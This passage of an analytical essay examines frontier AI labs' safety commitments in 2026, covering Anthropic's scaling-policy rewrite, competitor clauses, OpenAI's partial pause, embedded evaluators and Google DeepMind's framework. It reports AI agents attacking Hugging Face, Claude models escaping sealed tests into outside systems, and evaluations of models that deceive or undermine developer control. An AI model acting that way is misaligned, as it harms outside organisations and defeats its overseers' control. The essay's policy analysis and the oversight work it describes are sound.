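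The rewrite also removed the threshold that Anthropic was closest to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident. Version 3.0 keeps only a much higher threshold, a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

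### What it promised instead

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It may argue that its model adds little to the danger that rivals already create. But if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

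If Anthropic also thinks the risk from the industry's models is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to press for regulation. This rule keeps part of METR's 2023 exception but drops the requirement to exhaust the alternatives first.

The second new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not firm commitments. Anthropic will grade its own progress, and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April it had met two goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, so this is little evidence yet that the Roadmap makes Anthropic do difficult things. Anthropic did replace the launch goal with more detailed goals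 for the projects now under way.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Anthropic would lose few customers by waiting in either situation. But the conditions are hard to meet, because neither promise applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and has not contained the risk.

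Lastly, Anthropic added a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this. The promise nearly makes the race to the top company policy, including its weakness on expensive safeguards.

### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four times by July. In April, after readers questioned the wording, it clarified that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes that in other circumstances too it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

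Other changes strengthened outside checks. Since late April, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. In July, Anthropic also promised to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it narrowed access to the full text from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

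Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research in July. A model does not cross it if the overall pace of AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably continue, whereas the threshold is meant for a sudden acceleration. It concedes that this has been difficult to define. Under the new definition, a lab could rely heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold.

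### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023. He says the idea was never meant to make one company pause alone, and he also gives more practical reasons for dropping the commitment. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pause, so its staff had a strong incentive to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, although he thinks the company's judgements were reasonable. The difficult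 decision about Opus 4.6 shows why the pressure mattered.

He also argues that the next set of safeguards was out of reach. Protecting model weights from states might mean pausing development for years, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. In his experience, a public goal motivates a company when it is ambitious but possible. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic build strong defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons, but says preparing for ASL-4 did not create the same urgency.

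Finally, Karnofsky doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused without such evidence would look alarmist while its competitors raised money and hired. He does not rule out pausing alone in other circumstances.

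These arguments are persuasive against a promise to stop automatically for as long as it takes, but they apply less to smaller sacrifices. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would give a rival the lead, so the fear of falling behind doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

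The main argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it. It may well be, but any developer can believe this about itself, and if all of them do, none will stop. Regulation is the obvious solution, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push for it harder than it does if it takes its own reasoning seriously. Anthropic blamed the political climate, writing in its announcement, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known by then, and that he had wanted the change since February 2025. The timing probably had more to do with Anthropic approaching thresholds it couldn't meet.

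### Whether the old promise was binding

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, fearing that without the pause commitment Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted more scrutiny, perhaps from regulators, than a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and defends the release anyway.

They viewed the change more favourably after considering Anthropic's realistic options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which they already thought unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and used its competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its model added. Or it could admit, as it did, that it wouldn't pause alone. They preferred the admission, and they valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company was then publishing in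 a structured way. They still worry that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work.

Other critics had understood the pause commitment as binding and thought Anthropic had misled them. Defenders point out that the old policy always had an escape clause, but the clause had changed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards.

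Readers who took the 2023 policy to be nearly unconditional were right. The commitment became much weaker sixteen months before the rewrite, but few readers would have noticed, because Anthropic put the wider exception in a footnote and kept the firm commitment in the opening lines. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

### How competitor clauses spread

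By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their risks with those of competitors' models in some way, according to Williams and colleagues. The table covers the four with the clearest wording.

| Date | Developer | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | May loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without "equivalent" ones |
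| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | Thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May "adjust" its safeguards if a rival's High or Critical model lacks "comparable" ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | May adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
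| February 2026 | Anthropic | Recommends stronger safeguards to all, and commits to them only if it leads or all rivals have them |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first frameworks. Google DeepMind later added a broad one, then removed it in September 2025 and kept a narrower provision about security. OpenAI attached stricter conditions to its clause than Anthropic did, promising to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the rival whose model had prompted it.

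To use a clause like this properly, a company has to show that a competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it couldn't say for certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company makes them worse even if it is no more careless than the first. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

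They also describe how standards could fall step by step. In an invented example, five companies in turn each accept 10% more risk than the last, because each considers 10% too small to matter. The fifth then accepts about 1.6 times the original risk (1.1⁵). OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop this if OpenAI could measure the difference.

A weakening of norms can evidently spread between companies, but it is harder to show that Anthropic caused this one. It was the first of the four to adopt a broad clause, four months before Google DeepMind and six before OpenAI. Their clauses are similar to Anthropic's, especially OpenAI's. But OpenAI's stated reason was that a rival's poorly protected model would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve, and any company might have worked that out for itself. All four faced the same competition, and METR had suggested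 an exception in 2023. The evidence that Anthropic spread the clauses is about as good as the evidence that it led the industry to adopt frameworks in the first place, so anyone who gives it most of the credit for the frameworks should probably give it some of the blame for the clauses.

### How OpenAI responded in 2026

Karnofsky hoped other companies would copy the new policy. He no longer expects them to compete much over the wording of their frameworks. He now thinks committed staff at some companies do useful things under a framework, and competitors then feel pressure to match whatever is visible. Williams and Freund feared rivals would treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, soon had to apply its own highest threshold, so its conduct is a good test of both expectations.

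Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in February safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cybersecurity rating, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which had not been demonstrated. In July, OpenAI models reportedly worked on their own for days while attacking Hugging Face.

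On 7 August OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

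Six months after Anthropic explained why it couldn't promise to pause alone, OpenAI did pause alone, at least in part. This doesn't refute Anthropic's reasoning, because two weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind, and OpenAI had just learned that its models had broken into another company's systems. But the pause is evidence that a frontier company may stop some of its work because of a threshold it set for itself.

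OpenAI is also replacing the framework that contained the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on the day of the announcement, though OpenAI said it would "evolve" the document. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. The finished framework does not seem to have appeared by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a review at each stage of development. It is therefore too early to know whether OpenAI will keep its commitment to pause at the Critical level.

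It is also somewhat unclear who will apply the new rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, though OpenAI denies having done so.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It resembles the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. OpenAI is stricter about timing because it wants the documentation before training continues, while Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule. But in its August announcement, OpenAI gives the Hugging Face attack and Astra as its reasons, does not mention Anthropic, and takes the idea of safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The incident explains the change better than Anthropic's example does.

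The resemblance to Anthropic is closer in OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised around five values in October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compared the new version with Anthropic's written principles for Claude, but the comparison is CNA's own, and the Model Spec is not a safety framework.

OpenAI now shares Anthropic's diagnosis. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes OpenAI's call for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. Because the two companies compete for the same customers, they could easily have reached that conclusion separately.

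If other developers start publishing something like Risk Reports, the law will be a likely reason. Williams and Freund observe that the reports contain broadly the same information that companies already have to provide under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic adds a public explanation of why it decided to go ahead, so a similar explanation in rivals' documents would be better evidence that they followed its example.

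### Pressure from competitors, not owners

As with the first policy, Anthropic didn't need any partner's consent for the rewrite. Its published reasons concern competitors and the lack of regulation. A Bloomberg report in The Star also describes pressure to make money and keep up with rivals, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Pentagon was threatening the company that same week, but that dispute was over military use of Claude.

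Anthropic, an independent lab, gave up its most demanding promise without an owner telling it to. This weakens the idea that independence is enough to preserve the example a lab sets for the industry. A subsidiary might not have done better, because its parent company would compete in the same market and could have made the same decision. Pressure from Anthropic's investors and suppliers may also have contributed, since its computing bills make delay more expensive.

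Independence did affect what Anthropic put in the promise's place. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can now demand an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. A lab inside a larger company could set up a similar body, but the parent could normally abolish it.

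## Restricted releases and embedded evaluators in 2026

Safety frameworks took about two years to spread, which gave governments plenty of time to ask for them. Two practices from 2026 spread faster, so it is easier to see who was responding to whom. In April, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. In September, OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber functions of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. That month, Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the same day.

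### Keeping dangerous abilities from the public

Anthropic was worried about Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A restricted release gives up most of a model's customers, but the selected organisations can use the model to fix flaws in their own software before attackers have anything similar.

OpenAI restricted a release before Anthropic did. It withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, and Amodei worked there at the time. OpenAI was also earlier to treat one of its models as a serious cyber risk, rating GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in February 2026, but it released that model anyway. Of the two companies, Anthropic was the first to withhold an entire model from the public because of cyber risk.

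OpenAI's restriction on Astra was narrower, since it released the model and held back only some of its abilities. It did so because Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI reached that conclusion weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it had good reason to restrict the model whatever a competitor did in April. Both companies were also dealing with rapid improvement in AI coding. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Models with that much coding skill are probably also good at breaking software.

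Restricting a release costs much less than delaying one, especially if the company restricts only a few functions and sells the rest, so competition could spread this safeguard without a law. Anthropic may have helped by showing that a company could hold back its best model for a while and still prosper, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have given that as a reason.

### The promise of 12 September

The case for Anthropic's influence is much stronger for embedded evaluators than for safety frameworks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the September essay in which Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He blamed the speed mainly on recursive self-improvement, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He singled out METR as a suitable embedded evaluator, and embedding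 evaluators was the only proposal Anthropic adopted on its own. Altman replied directly, pledging "employee-like access." Rivals made no comparable reply on safety frameworks, which they publicly explained by pointing to governments.

The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also backed the general idea of slowing down, according to Reuters' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it, and does not list Meta on either side. Agreeing that everyone should slow down does not commit a company to act until everyone does. Among these rivals, only OpenAI seems to have matched the specific promise about evaluators.

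The idea was older than the essay. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR was studying whether AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. Google and Meta had therefore given an outside evaluator partial access seven months before Amodei asked companies to do so. Anthropic added a promise of much deeper and more continuous access. As with responsible scaling policies, METR had done much of the groundwork, and Anthropic was the first large company to commit publicly.

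### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, was an odd choice. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses, a standard Accenture plainly does not meet.

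METR is a stronger choice because it takes no payment for its assessments, though labs give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

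Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a bit generous, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and banks can't choose their examiners. Experts raised this concern, among others, with Reuters.

Publication was harder to agree on than access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. In the end, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to redact narrow, predefined categories of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

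None of the three pieces of work METR published on Anthropic that autumn came from the new embedded team. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They read only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it did not veto or redact anything.

The other two, from 5 November, drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and thought most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. METR cautioned that the effect might be limited to well-specified tasks.

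This finding bears on Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold at two years of AI progress in one year, though against an older baseline. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, and it found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic let METR say this two weeks before the company's shares go on sale, when outside criticism is useful.

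METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counted.

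McCandlish also said that this work began well before the September commitment and is separate from it. Anthropic therefore can't count the November findings as results of its pledge, though they show what evaluators with good access can find. The embedded team doesn't seem to have published anything under the new terms by the end of November.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, a month after Anthropic's agreement with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar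 behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

All four are credible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion because it thought it could do more good without being bought. But he thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

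The table compares the terms at the two companies.

| Company | Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
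| Anthropic | Accenture | Early stage, more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI | METR | Records and checkpoints from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
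| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Researchers who analyse models during training | Publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. But it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can report which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can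 establish it independently.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR's report as carried by Boise State Public Radio, also gives a reason to doubt that it will. OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

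A fired employee is not a neutral witness, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first phase with a fuller assessment, based on broader access, in early 2027. Still, at the end of November no findings had been published under OpenAI's signed agreements, which were weaker than Anthropic's with METR.

### Other reasons to let evaluators in

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. Google disclosed an incident of its own. Employees of several labs had also signed a joint letter in July, adding pressure from inside the companies.

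These incidents were reason enough to use embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. To catch an attack like that, an evaluator has to be inside the company while it trains and uses its models. Apollo also says it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so its plans probably predate Amodei's essay. OpenAI had already brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack.

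Governments then became involved. On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The next day, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry, and in the week of OpenAI's announcement California sued the company over 80 alleged incidents of lost control.

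Altman made his pledge 17 days before the accord, so the accord can't explain it, but it may well explain what OpenAI eventually did. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it wrote that the programme supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord calls for independent assessments of a company's safety controls, which OpenAI's programme plausibly provides. Altman had gone further and promised employee-like access, which OpenAI has not delivered. Anthropic's example was enough to get a bold promise out of OpenAI within a day, but the terms of OpenAI's contracts look much more like what it had agreed with the White House.

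Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* argues that political pressure forced it to act. No law required the programme, but OpenAI faced a state lawsuit and a federal investigation, so it had a lot to gain from showing that outsiders were checking its work. Even without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have expanded outside evaluation after that summer. It might not have promised employee-like access, though, and its critics would then have had no public promise to judge it by.

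The accord could lead Google, Meta and xAI to adopt outside evaluation sooner than competition would. Amodei's essay may also have influenced the accord, given the dates, but there is no clear evidence of a link, and independent auditing is a familiar idea from finance.

### Slowing down, but only together

A lab that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and accepts some embarrassment, but a lab that slows down loses customers, and Anthropic's conduct is less impressive there. Ten days after Amodei's essay, it released what it called its most powerful model yet. That doesn't contradict the essay, since he was asking for coordination and the model was presumably almost ready when he wrote it. But OpenAI had already stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, alone and before any agreement. Anthropic was therefore not the lab setting the example on pausing, although OpenAI was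 responding to a failure of its own.

Anthropic's share prospectus clarifies the limits of its offer to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only jointly with other labs, which fits its reasons for dropping the pause commitment. More surprisingly, he finds that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. According to the essay, this same process is why progress is dangerously fast.

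Anthropic does promise some limits. In its prospectus, the company says it is unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision, and it discusses policies "to keep humans in control of frontier model development," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. But Anthropic could keep humans in control and still move much faster than it does now. METR found that human researchers were in charge at Anthropic during a year when the pace of progress roughly doubled.

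Observers disagree about how openly Anthropic warned investors. Reuters, which saw a draft of the prospectus in September, found that risk factors took up nearly a third of it, including the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." After reading the public filing, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write these documents to protect a company from lawsuits, so a long list of risks doesn't prove candour, and Anthropic might still slow down despite its cautious wording about doing so. But a company uses its prospectus to tell investors what they are buying, and these investors have little reason to expect Anthropic to fall behind on purpose.

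### The protests at the listing

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered in New York and San Francisco with different complaints. In New York, climate and left-wing groups held signs such as "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI," according to *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026). In San Francisco, more than 100 people, including AI safety researchers, stood outside Anthropic's headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, wanted the company to lobby governments to ban recursive self-improvement. "At this point, the companies are the problem," he said. Petitioners had made a similar appeal the day before, and *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports critics' charge that Anthropic had retreated on its promises about regulation.

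Amodei answered that day with the race-to-the-top argument and his promise not to bend to business or political pressure. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum and joined the San Francisco protest, worries that the listing will push Anthropic to protect its competitive lead by developing AI more aggressively. The founders' control of the votes partly addresses this worry, since outside shareholders can't order them to hurry. But the founders are shareholders too, and *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (Bond, 2026) reports that each still holds a stake of about $23 billion after selling about $280 million. Amodei can refuse an investor's demand, but he may find it harder to notice himself bending to business pressure if the business plan already calls for going faster.

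## Google DeepMind, a safety-minded lab inside a parent company

Unlike Anthropic's founders, who kept a majority of the votes when they took their company public, DeepMind's founders sold all of theirs when Google bought the London lab in 2014. At the time, few AI companies worried about the dangers of what they were building. No other safety-minded lab has spent as long inside a large technology company. Twelve years later, Google DeepMind still publishes safety research and a safety framework, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, continues to warn of catastrophic risks. It is less clear that the lab can make Google keep commitments that would be expensive or embarrassing.

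### Who decides

DeepMind's founders tried to keep some independence from Google. They reportedly sold on the condition that Google would keep their technology out of military use and set up an ethics board. They then negotiated for years over a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal form used by non-profit groups among the options. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review the lab's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He gained staff and influence inside Google, but his lab now had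 to build the models for Google's products, which left it further than ever from the separate status he had wanted.

The lab has more authority over individual releases. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, and other forums review the applications that Google builds with them. A council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks of more general AI. Formally, the lab decides whether a Gemini model is ready. But Google has not explained in its safety framework who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree, as a member of GovAI's team points out in a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Outsiders can usually see only who announced and defended a decision.

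### The framework in practice

Google DeepMind first published its framework eight months after Anthropic's and has revised it three times. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the previous version in April.

Google tests a new model before its first release outside the company to find out how close it is to a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it could contribute to severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, because a model may improve before the next full round of tests. Crossing this threshold triggers a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, and an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model.

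Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of this tier's thresholds when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could undermine human control. Google will then periodically reassess the risk, including the risk from models that only its employees use. The GovAI reviewer thinks other companies should consider a similar tier, but calls the definition of this threshold vague.

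The requirements for stopping are weaker. Google must have adequate protections against misuse before it releases a dangerous model, but not before it continues training the model or lets employees use it. It needs adequate security to continue training, but it can treat its security as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google may also conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has few protections.

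For a model that could replace any team of AI researchers at Google, Google DeepMind recommends security that could probably withstand many state attackers, but stresses that the whole field has to adopt it. Anthropic, which has no parent company, ended up in roughly the same place, with a rewritten policy that leaves its strictest security standard as a recommendation to the industry. Ownership by Google therefore can't be what makes developers reluctant to adopt such strict security alone.

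The lab's own people wrote the earlier versions. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0, it credited several of them by name and said it hoped to help establish common standards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), also from the lab, wrote the post that accompanied version 3.0. Version 3.1 uses "Google" throughout instead of "Google DeepMind", and the company issued no press release for it. The name change may be a legal formality, since regulators deal with Google. It could also strengthen the promises by committing the whole company, or make them easier for Google's management to change.

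The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes the fact that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't appear to have written a separate framework for regulators. But the reviewer found less outside accountability at Google than at Anthropic, which must seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. Google has made no similar commitment, and it doesn't publish Risk Reports.

The framework also contains a rare acknowledgement of Anthropic's influence. Google writes that the "broader conversation" on such frameworks informed its own, and a footnote lists Anthropic's policy updates along with documents from OpenAI, METR and the British government. The footnote shows that Google's staff follow what Anthropic publishes, but because it dates from 2026, it doesn't show why Google published its first framework in 2024.

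### Research and reach

Google DeepMind has kept publishing safety research. In March 2025 its researchers published a method for testing how much AI could help at each stage of a cyberattack. In April they set out an approach to building highly capable AI safely, assuming it could arrive by 2030. In December they described how danger might arise from many narrower AI agents working together, and proposed safeguards for the whole system, such as circuit breakers. Google lists all three in its *Progress Report*, so it is clearly happy to advertise this work, but none of it required Google to delay a product.

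The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and had become more reluctant to release results that made Gemini look bad next to rival models. A lab that holds back unflattering results about its own model is a less useful example to others, even if it publishes a lot about safety.

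According to the newspaper's account, these rules were DeepMind's, not Google's. But the merger had given the lab a flagship product, and researchers at an independent company with such a product are also tempted to protect it. Anthropic also had rivals in mind when it redacted METR's evidence.

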